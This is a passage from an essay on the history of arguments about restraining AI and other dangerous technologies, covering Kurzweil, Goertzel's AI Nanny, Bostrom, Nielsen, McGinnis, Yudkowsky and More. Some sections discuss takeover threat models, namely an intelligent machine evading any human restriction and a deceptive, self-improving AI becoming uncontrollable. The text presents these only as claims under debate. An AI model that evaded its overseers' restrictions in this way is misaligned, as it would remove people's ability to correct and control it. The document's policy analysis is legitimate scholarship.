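In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil accepted relinquishment "at the right level". He rejected giving up all technology, as Theodore Kaczynski wanted, and stopping further progress, as the environmental writer Bill McKibben proposed. He also rejected giving up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. He argued that nanotechnology resulted from engineers making things smaller in electronics, medicine, energy and many other industries, so a government could not close it as a single programme.

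"Fine-grained relinquishment" was his name for giving up particular dangerous things within a field. He gave three main examples:

- Engineers would not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He took this rule from the Foresight Institute but made exceptions for a nanotechnological immune system to protect the planet and for probes sent to other planetary systems.
- Self-copying machines would not carry their own copying instructions. Under a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, they would have to get the instructions from a secure central server.
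- Scientists would sometimes pause a specific line of research. In the 1970s, biologists stopped some gene-splicing work for ten months and then agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in California. Kurzweil thought such pauses might occasionally be necessary, though probably not in nanotechnology.

Kurzweil also counted ordinary safety regulation as fine-grained relinquishment, so the term covered much of what governments already did. The immune system is a large exception, because its machines could do what the first rule prohibits. Kurzweil raised this problem in the book through an imaginary conversation. Charles Darwin suggests that a hacker might switch on the system's ability to copy itself without end, and Kurzweil answers only that people will have to be careful.

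None of this applied to AI. Kurzweil thought an intelligent machine would find its way around any technical restriction designed by less intelligent people. He mainly proposed that people encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in their own society, so that the machines they built would share those values. He admitted this was vague. He also trusted an open market to develop AI in small steps, each of which customers would have to accept. But customers can judge only how a product affects them, so they may buy a machine that endangers everyone else.

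### The underground argument

Kurzweil thought that only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop progress in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and that even this would probably not make people safer. Like Yudkowsky, he expected a ban to stop mostly the responsible researchers. Work on weapons would then continue in secret, but work on defences would stop because those researchers would have been the ones doing it.

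Kurzweil again used computer viruses as evidence. He thought defences had kept up because knowledge of viruses was widespread and the software industry was almost unregulated. In biotechnology, by contrast, a scientist developing a vaccine needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, while a terrorist does not. He wanted faster approval and tens of billions of dollars a year for defences.

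The comparison is weaker for irreversible harms, since a population can't be restored from a backup as a computer can. Kurzweil replied that dangerous technologies would provoke a much stronger defensive effort, and that most virus writers would not release something they expected to kill people. But a few might, and that would be enough to cause such harm. Secret work could also defeat his narrower restrictions. He conceded that a determined opponent could get around Merkle's design, much as people had got around the copy protection on music files. The argument does show that a ban should exempt defensive research, but such a ban could still cover everything else.

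He also claimed that each year of delay in treatments for heart disease led to a million American deaths. That is hard to believe, because fewer than a million Americans were dying of it each year.

### How Kurzweil used the two principles

Kurzweil mentioned both principles in one paragraph on existential risks. He noted that there were competing interpretations of the precautionary principle. He summarised it as a rule against any action that some scientists think has even a small risk of a profoundly bad result, which is much stricter than the Rio wording. He credited Max More with explaining the principle's limitations and described the proactionary principle as balancing the risks of action against those of inaction. That description includes More's comparison of harms but omits More's burden of proof.

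Kurzweil used More's principle to argue against relinquishing whole fields, but a few paragraphs later he cited the precautionary principle with approval. Although he thought it very unlikely that a particle accelerator would set off a destructive chain reaction, he wrote that the principle should lead people to take the possibility seriously. He wanted physicists to analyse the danger carefully before they ran new classes of experiments.

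Kurzweil had reached his basic position before More wrote anything on the subject. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he replied to Joy that these technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped fund OpenCog, Ben Goertzel's open-source project to build general AI, and he held the title of director of research at the institute. By 2010, admirers of the institute were writing to him that building such a machine without proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone. In a blog post that IEET republished, he answered what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

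Goertzel had never found a clear argument for this claim, so he reconstructed one from four premises. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose them. A machine that reached a certain level would be fairly likely to make itself vastly more intelligent before anyone could stop it. The resulting mind would probably not respect people's right to exist unless its design was provably Friendly.

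He found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. Human values had changed throughout history, which suggested to him that they were robust. He thought a sudden jump in intelligence was possible, but only after a machine had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion about how a jump would end if the machine seemed friendly but nobody had proved it was.

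He also doubted that anyone could prove a machine safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists revise, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He suspected that any intelligent machine running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, argued that developers without a guarantee of safety still had options between holding back the research and proceeding recklessly.

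His own plan was to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and study their intelligence and ethics. Humanity would then decide what to do next, which might be to continue, pause, or build a machine to watch over everyone. The plan depends on early systems showing how later, more intelligent ones will behave.

Goertzel named neither the precautionary nor the proactionary principle, though parts of his argument resemble More's. He counted the people who would die while AI research waited, and he insisted that showing a disaster is possible is very different from showing it is likely. He gave no probability of his own, and rejecting the claim that disaster is highly likely doesn't settle the policy. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 10% would also reject the Scary Idea and might still want a pause.

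### The AI Nanny

A year later, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) seriously considered a much stronger form of control. He described a machine about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a large force of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inclined not to change its goals, increase its own intelligence quickly, or do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

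Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" to delay far more powerful machines while people worked out how to build them safely. He thought halting technology was impracticable, and he expected small groups to be able to do more and more damage with less money and education. He doubted that Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment could work without the AI Nanny, because government agencies were too slow to enforce it. If the United States alone gave up AI, he expected China and Russia to see an opportunity rather than follow its example.

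Goertzel returned to the subject in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if machines far more intelligent than people did not appear within a few centuries, the most likely reason would be that people or human-level machines had given up trying to build them. Goertzel presents the AI Nanny as one way this might happen. He considers both a temporary version and one that would prevent such machines forever, which would be relinquishment enforced by a machine. In 2011 he had called permanent or very long restrictions undesirable.

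Installing the machine would require either close cooperation among the most powerful governments or one group acting without everyone else's permission. Goertzel thought both were conceivable, and expected governments to cooperate more readily once the dangers became obvious. But governments that could agree on this might also agree on a moratorium, which would not require handing control of the world to a machine.

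Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had already argued that the hardest of these was keeping a machine's goals stable while it radically rewrote itself, and that the AI Nanny would not rewrite itself in this way. This is a reasonable answer on self-modification, but the designers would still have to specify the goals correctly. In 2010 Goertzel thought nobody knew how to define safety precisely. In 2011 he proposed making the machine open to the possibility that it had misunderstood its goals, but he admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

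### Who restricts what, and who has to prove it

| Position | What it would restrict | Who would do it | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Dangerous technologies until defences exist, but not superintelligence | States acting together, by force if necessary | No general rule |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Nothing by law; superintelligence should come soon but carefully | The developers | In practice, on those who want delay |
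| Kurzweil, 2005 | Self-copying machines and particular experiments, but not AI | Researchers, through guidelines, and regulators | On those who want to give up a whole field |
| Goertzel's post on IEET, 2010 | Nothing yet; perhaps a pause after studying early systems | Humanity collectively | On those who predict disaster |
| Goertzel, 2011 | Any technology that threatens the AI Nanny's work, for up to 200 years | The machine | On nobody in particular; the machine decides |

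Most entries in the last column are inferences. Only Bostrom discussed the burden of proof by name, in a footnote to the 2002 paper. He thought the precautionary principle contained a "core wisdom", but that stronger versions, such as those about where the burden lies, could easily become "unreasonably simplistic". This criticism fits the Wingspread statement and would also fit the proactionary principle, which More had not yet written. In Bostrom's assembler example, however, the burden is clearly on the developer, since a country that goes ahead without adequate regulation counts as an aggressor even if no one has shown that it means harm.

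### Does ordering need less enforcement and foresight than a ban?

Slowing a dangerous technology takes some enforcement, but less than a permanent ban, because the delay has to last only until the defence is ready. Delays may also be easier to achieve than Bostrom thought. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) found Bostrom too dismissive of bans as partial solutions. A partial ban can be worth having, just as a lock is worth having even though it does not stop a determined burglar. Nielsen thought public opposition had probably stopped or considerably delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive, without any law against them. A technology's commercial potential therefore depends partly on public opinion and policy.

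Nielsen's other example was ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018, the United States pressed the company to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead was surprisingly hard to copy, and he thought catching up might take well over a decade. Bostrom's argument was about technologies that need no large factories, so it is much weaker for any technology that depends on advanced chips.

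However, ordering technologies requires more foresight than banning one, because people have to judge not only whether a technology is dangerous but also how it will affect the others. Nielsen showed how often well-informed people disagree about this. A country with a missile shield may be more willing to strike first, even though the shield looks defensive. A link between brains and computers might help people keep up with intelligent machines, or it might help companies and governments control people. Even vaccines can help an attacker who withholds them from the other side.

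Superintelligence was one of Nielsen's disputed cases. Bostrom had classed it as protective because it would speed up work on nanotechnology, but this helps only if it speeds up defences more than weapons. Nielsen suspected that by 2024 few people would still class it that way. Around 2002, many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, but this had since reversed. He wondered how far people were simply treating the danger they heard about most as the one that needed a defence. He did not completely reject Bostrom's view, and was coming to think that superintelligence might be essential for developing other defences. He recommended that independent reviewers regularly reassess what counts as protective.

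Funding protective research doesn't require worldwide agreement, which makes it the best reply to the problem of enforcement. Yudkowsky's selective support had the same advantage. Bostrom noted in 2002 that a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risks but would be "a drop in the ocean" if spent on world peace. Governments can contribute too. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, John McGinnis proposed in 2010 that panels of computer and cognitive scientists choose AI projects that combined progress with safeguards, as the US National Institutes of Health does for medical research. He thought expert review would handle technical questions better than regulation.

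Funding matters most where the market does not provide safety. Nielsen uses the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, as an example of the market providing it. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the aircraft never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Companies have much less reason to prevent harms that are distant, hard to measure or spread over people who are not their customers, and existential risks usually have all three features.

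Funding does not slow down the dangerous technology, though, and may speed it up. Nielsen, like many others, had argued that some work on AI safety had plausibly brought superintelligence closer. If a weapon is ten years away and the defence against it is fifteen years away, there will be five years without protection. Research that brings the defence forward by four years reduces this gap to one year. If it also brings the weapon forward by two years, the gap is three years, and somebody still has to restrain the weapon for that long. A restriction with the earlier 2% annual chance of failure has a 94% chance of lasting three years, compared with 90% for five. Without any restriction, closing the gap would require research to bring the defence forward by at least five years more than the weapon.

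## Whether the dispute caused the reluctance to restrain AI

Several of the people who argued against restricting AI belonged to the same circle as Max More, so the dispute over precaution may have shaped their views. More's principle may have persuaded them directly, or an older enthusiasm for technology may have produced both his principle and their arguments. They may also have opposed a ban only because they thought it would fail, as people with no interest in transhumanism also did.

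### Dates and citations

Yudkowsky finished his policy chapter in June 2001, almost three years before More's first draft of the proactionary principle, so More's text cannot have influenced it. The text could have influenced later work, such as Kurzweil's 2005 book or Goertzel's posts of 2010 and 2011, but Kurzweil had already given his basic answer to Joy in 2000.

More's opinions were older than his principle, however. In a press release of 18 May 2000, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, he wrote that relinquishing genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics and AI "will not promote our survival and is unethical" (More, 2000). He sent it to the media and to the extropians' mailing list. In a longer essay, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, he complained that Joy had ignored earlier work. Kurzweil's website republished the essay in February 2001, four months before Yudkowsky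 completed his chapter. More could therefore have influenced Yudkowsky by means other than the principle.

The precautionary principle was also well established by 2001, so someone writing that year could have been reacting against it without being influenced by More.

Early writing on AI risk rarely cited either principle. Bostrom commented on the precautionary principle in a footnote in 2002. Kurzweil cited both principles in 2005, but neither was his reason for not restricting AI. That year, the philosopher Steve Clarke wrote an article on precaution and future technologies to test the logic of the precautionary principle. Goertzel's post on the "Scary Idea" named neither principle.

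A missing citation is weak evidence against influence, because people seldom cite the attitudes they grew up with. It is stronger evidence against the influence of More's text than against that of the surrounding culture, because a writer who had taken an argument from a named principle could easily have said so, as Kurzweil did.

### Yudkowsky's account of his own reasons

The best evidence for the older culture's influence is Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia*, in which he described how he came to his views on technology. His father used to say that if the present system had been in place a century ago, the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out* by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. Pournelle was answering warnings from the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome that the Earth was running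 out of resources and that famine was only years away.

Yudkowsky grew up seeing scientists and engineers on one side and, on the other, the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. He also disliked people in the middle, who set up committees to display their caution and said that technology benefits humanity when properly regulated. When he started thinking about the dangers of technology, he was already "allergized" to reminders that it has risks as well as benefits. He assumed that anyone who gave one wanted either easy applause or a way to regulate the technology out of existence.

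In 2008 he still thought the allergy had some basis. As evidence, he gave figures for deaths from slow drug approval. They closely match Dale Gieringer's, but he gave them per year instead of per decade, which makes the losses ten times as large.

The essay helps explain why Yudkowsky's 2001 chapter rejected regulation as firmly as relinquishment. The people in the middle wanted regulation, and he recalled that any retreat from going straight ahead "felt like joining the pretenders to Deep Wisdom".

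Yudkowsky's confidence first wavered in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Other technophiles claimed that defence would be easy, and some proposed unassailable walls of a diamond-like material. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. While arguing, he noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive.

He decided that people had to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to do that, but now he had "a different reason".

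If somebody discovers a danger of extinction and keeps exactly the same plan, the new reason for the plan is probably not the main one. So some of Yudkowsky's case for hurrying AI in 2001 was probably a defence of something he already wanted to do. But he wrote his essay about this roughly ten years after the event, to show how a clever person can rationalise, and the lesson works better if his younger self looks worse. He was also explaining why he wanted AI early, and did not mention his argument that a ban would put careless developers in the lead. He may have reached that argument separately, and it could be a good one however he reached it.

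Yudkowsky named his father, Pournelle and science fiction as his influences. He did not mention More or either of the two principles. He did not blame Pournelle, who had often warned that anyone who seals a pressure suit carelessly even once in space will die. Yudkowsky thought his own personality had led him to pick out the hopeful parts.

Like Pournelle, More argued against the Malthusian view of growth. His April 2024 post "Limits of Limits to Growth", whose title refers to the Club of Rome's best-known report, *The Limits to Growth*, is about "the fatal flaws in Malthusian thinking". A post from 2024 can't show what formed More's views decades earlier, but it is consistent with the idea that both men drew on an older debate about resources and growth. If they did, Yudkowsky could have reached his position without learning it from More.

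### A law professor's version of the argument

Transhumanists were not alone in arguing that a ban on AI would fail, so their culture is not the obvious explanation for that view. John McGinnis, the Northwestern University law professor who proposed expert panels to fund safe AI, made much the same argument in a law review. His article, *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis 2010), examined what laws Joy's proposal would require.

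He thought that if only the United States gave up AI, hostile governments would have even more reason to develop it. A worldwide treaty would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and Iran and North Korea had shown how hard those were to overcome. Compliance would be even harder to check than it is for nuclear weapons. There are only a few ways to build a nuclear bomb, and all need large facilities, whereas there are many routes to general AI and people could do the research in a garage or a college. For the same reason, he doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

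McGinnis also criticised Joy's proposed oath for scientists. He argued that many would refuse it because they did not share Joy's predictions. Governments would not let their scientists keep it, since computing mattered too much to defence, and companies would pay people well to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply could not tell which discoveries would eventually lead to general AI.

McGinnis relied a good deal on the transhumanists, so his case was not fully independent of theirs. Of his 72 notes, seven cite the Singularity Institute's plan for Friendly AI and six cite Kurzweil. He took from Kurzweil the forecast that computers would match the brain's raw capacity between 2025 and 2030. He cited the institute when he argued that people wrongly expect a machine to have a human desire for power, which evolution gave to animals but AI need not have.

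McGinnis's argument that a ban would fail has different sources. The five notes in that part of the essay cite Joy, two articles on nuclear proliferation, and an earlier article in which McGinnis and a colleague argued that American power benefits the rest of the world. Another note cites the institute's objections to regulation and relinquishment, so he had read them. In that note he disagreed with the institute's apparent preference for leaving AI alone, because he wanted the government to fund Friendly AI research.

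McGinnis therefore provides only partly independent evidence. Still, he could have built his argument about rivalry and inspection entirely from what lawyers already knew about nuclear weapons. A preference for innovation may have contributed to it, since he worried that false perceptions of risk would "smother beneficial innovations". Max More would have agreed, but so would many American lawyers and economists who had never heard of the extropians.

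Part of the argument depended on conditions in 2010, when a college could afford serious AI research. The most capable systems now need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and ASML's near-monopoly on the machines that print those chips gives governments something to inspect and control. The argument from rivalry has lasted better because it requires only that governments want AI and distrust one another.

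Bill Hibbard's position also suggests that people could doubt that a ban was feasible without disliking government. He had argued on transhumanist mailing lists that prohibition was technically impossible, but he wanted the strictest regulation anybody there had proposed.

### Transhumanists who wanted restraint

The Transhumanist Declaration warned about extinction, which counts against the view that transhumanism led people to dismiss the danger. It also objected only to "unnecessary" prohibitions, implying that some might be necessary. By 2002, Bostrom, who had cofounded the association behind the declaration, was willing to support the use of force against a country that developed assemblers without adequate regulation.

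Other transhumanists wanted more to do with government. In a 2007 talk transcribed by IEET, James Hughes said he was trying to connect the movement with mainstream public policy. He called his own group "kind of lefty transhumanists". The libertarian politics that Goertzel had found among the extropians were common in the movement, but people could accept the movement's hopes for technology without being libertarians.

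Transhumanism may also have had an influence more subtly, by shaping what people counted as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. Its followers expect a technologically advanced future to contain enormous value, partly because posthuman lives would be more fulfilling, and they treat failing to reach that future as an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks this way will see a permanent ban on general AI as a disaster in itself, even if everybody lives comfortably under it. Bostrom had made a similar point about a permanent halt to technology.

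This is a plausible way for culture to produce reluctance without anyone mentioning either principle. But the same beliefs also make building AI badly a graver mistake, since extinction would destroy all of that future value too. Cremer and Kemp observe that the approach can justify "exceptional actions" to prevent a catastrophe. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed because of the size of the future. The beliefs weigh heavily against permanent relinquishment but support any temporary delay that makes survival more likely.

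### Yudkowsky asks for a halt

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Yudkowsky went further in an article for *Time*, calling for a moratorium on large training runs. The next day the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he had written the article, since governments seemed unlikely to agree. Yudkowsky said he had thought so too, until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were open to stopping. "I assumed that this concept had no popular support," he said. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly."

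New information that eased his doubts about feasibility can only partly explain this. He had heard that the public was more willing than he had thought, but he still did not expect governments to act.

He had also kept several of his older premises. In 2001 he had denied that delay would make Friendly AI easier, and in 2023 he still did not expect researchers to solve the problem within a few years. He still thought that better programs would keep making AI more capable even if governments limited computing power. He now wanted the extra time for a transhumanist project, human intelligence enhancement, so that smarter people could eventually deal with the problem. He even wanted an exception to the ban for AI trained only on biology.

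The larger change was in how dangerous he thought it was to go ahead. On the figures in his 2001 illustration, 20% for going ahead and 60% for failed restraint, restraint needed a success rate of more than two thirds. Suppose instead that going ahead carries a 95% risk and failed restraint a 99% risk. Restraint is then safer if its chance of success exceeds

1 − 0.95 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 4%.

An attempt with a 5% chance of success lowers the total risk from 95% to about 94%. Someone who expects almost everybody to die otherwise would take even that small improvement. Yudkowsky called his remaining options "Hail Mary passes", after the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

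His early case against restraint therefore depended on a fairly optimistic estimate of what would happen without it, although an objection about feasibility can sound purely practical. The 20% figure was an illustration with no data behind it. If his upbringing influenced his policy, it could well have done so by making him too confident that a small group could build a Friendly AI.

### More keeps the presumption for innovation

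In 2023, More opposed a pause in AI development. His essay of that year, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, drew a reply from the futurist David Wood. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) accused More of leaving people only two choices, to stop AI or to hurry to enjoy its benefits. More answered in a comment that his proposals would slow development compared with doing nothing. He wanted to hold the creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance. Applying the proactionary principle, he began with a presumption in favour of innovation, which he said did not mean "that no one should do anything to be cautious".

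He mainly wanted to avoid a central Department of AI. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an agency that had done the kind of harm he feared, and the economist Gordon Tullock on the incentives of officials. This objection is about how agencies behave, so evidence could change it. The presumption for innovation, by contrast, determines what happens when evidence is lacking. Liability is particularly weak here because nobody can sue after an extinction, a problem Joy had already noticed with nanotechnology.

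Wood also disputed More's treatment of probability. More had quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions that must all hold before AI destroys humanity, such as that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. Multiplying eight probabilities quickly produces a small number, about 0.4% if each is 50% and 17% if each is 80%.

Wood replied that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between AIs, so people should add the probabilities rather than multiply them. He grouped the failures into four families. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. More conceded most of this. He said he had been uneasy about multiplying and that the method suited only the scenario he was discussing. Even for that scenario, multiplying works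 only if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold, because an AI that is deceptive and improves itself is more likely to be uncontrollable.

Wood and More also returned to irreversible harm. Wood would accept local "harm" from AI, since people learn from it, but wanted a different approach wherever a failure might cause worldwide "ruin". More's reply about agencies did not address that distinction. If regulators are slow and self-interested, that is a reason to design a better institution, but it does not show that trial and error is safe.

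### What their disagreement shows

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky and More debated each other online, along with the researcher Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. An announcement, *AI and Human Change*, described the four as longtime friends and listed Yudkowsky as supporting a global halt and More as supporting the proactionary principle. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the transhumanists, all four had been influential on the extropians' list in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The writer thought the debate felt like a revival of the list.

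More pointed out that everybody is dying of ageing and that general AI might prevent those deaths. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Mindplex reports that he would count even a conventional war as a success if humanity survived. In 2001 he had argued that there was no "we" that could give up AI. His treaty is much closer to Bostrom's 2002 plan for assemblers than to that argument.

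An unsigned summary of the recording, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), quotes Yudkowsky as saying that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". More doubted that AIs with different designs and training would all turn against people, and he feared that only a worldwide authoritarian government could stop AI development. Yudkowsky thought any superintelligence whose inner workings nobody understood would lead to much the same outcome. Sandberg, whose view was somewhere between theirs, hoped that several imperfect layers of protection might be enough, though he accepted that the layers would eventually fail.

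Yudkowsky and More came from the same mailing list and both hoped to overcome ageing and human limits, yet they had come to support opposite policies. Their shared culture cannot explain that difference, but it may explain why they agreed in 2000 and 2001, when neither had seen how companies would build AI. Yudkowsky changed his mind as he became convinced that the companies did not understand their own systems. More was not convinced of this and kept his earlier view.

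Yudkowsky's remark about values is a little too simple, because the two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. More's rule lets development continue while the evidence is poor. That matters a great deal to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and isn't sure of the figure, but not to Yudkowsky, who thinks he knows what will happen. According to Stellar Moments, he told Sandberg that the title of his book was not "like it might maybe possibly kill you". The precautionary principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty. Yudkowsky's call for a halt does not need it, so he had not switched from one principle to the other.

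### The two principles in the debate now

The precautionary principle is much more prominent in arguments about AI now than it was in the 2000s, partly because opponents of restraint keep attacking it. The investor Marc Andreessen named it as an enemy in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and claimed that slowing AI would cause deaths. Like More, he counts the losses from delay, but he leaves out More's calls for proportionate measures, outside criticism and later review, which puts him closer than More to the caricature of the proactionary principle.

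The older dispute about resources has also resurfaced in the debate over AI. In a 2023 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the writer answered the open letter on pausing AI with a list of failed predictions. A secretary of the Smithsonian Institution had predicted that 75% of animal species would die out before 2000, and a geologist had warned in 2002 that a coming peak in oil production might lead to human extinction. The writer concluded that people should take fears about AI "with a grain of salt". Yudkowsky had learned the same lesson from Pournelle as a boy. A list of failed warnings has the opposite fault to the European Environment Agency's collection of ignored ones, because it leaves out the cases that turned out badly. It also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to compile the list.

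On the other side, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law. Combined with the human right to life, they argue, it would oblige governments to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even if scientists disagree about how likely that is. They think existing law leaves a gap. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to switch some systems off but does not directly address extinction.

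Druzin and colleagues use wording close to the Rio Declaration's, and they ask for regulation, which need not mean a ban. They admit that the exact legal content of the principle is still in dispute, and governments that have long resisted the word "principle" would probably reject a duty to regulate AI. The threshold is also a problem, because they start from general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", which is true of nearly any catastrophe somebody can describe, including one that AI might have prevented. Neil Manson's objection applies unless they also require a minimum standard of evidence. The case for such a duty is stronger now than it would have been in 2002, because there are real systems to study and many experts in the field are worried about them.

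The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, has since called for a moratorium on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support. The physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated the proposal in December 2025, in *Superintelligence: To Ban or Not to Ban?* Like the Wingspread statement, the proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives the public a say. Requiring public support goes beyond safety, because even a machine that every scientist thought harmless would need the public's consent.

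Some transhumanists are trying to weaken the case for hurry instead of arguing about who bears the burden of proof. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) proposed reducing the danger from AI by funding experiments on middle-aged mice. If treatments made the mice live much longer in good health, people would have less reason to think that only superintelligence could save them from ageing. Wood works part-time for the organisation that runs the experiments, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But Bostrom had made the same concession about longevity medicine, and the proposal addresses More's strongest reason for not waiting.

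The heads of AI companies have begun to ask for restraint too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* that he proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. The other two steps depend on competitors and foreign governments, so they face the objection about rivalry that Yudkowsky raised in 2001 and McGinnis in 2010.
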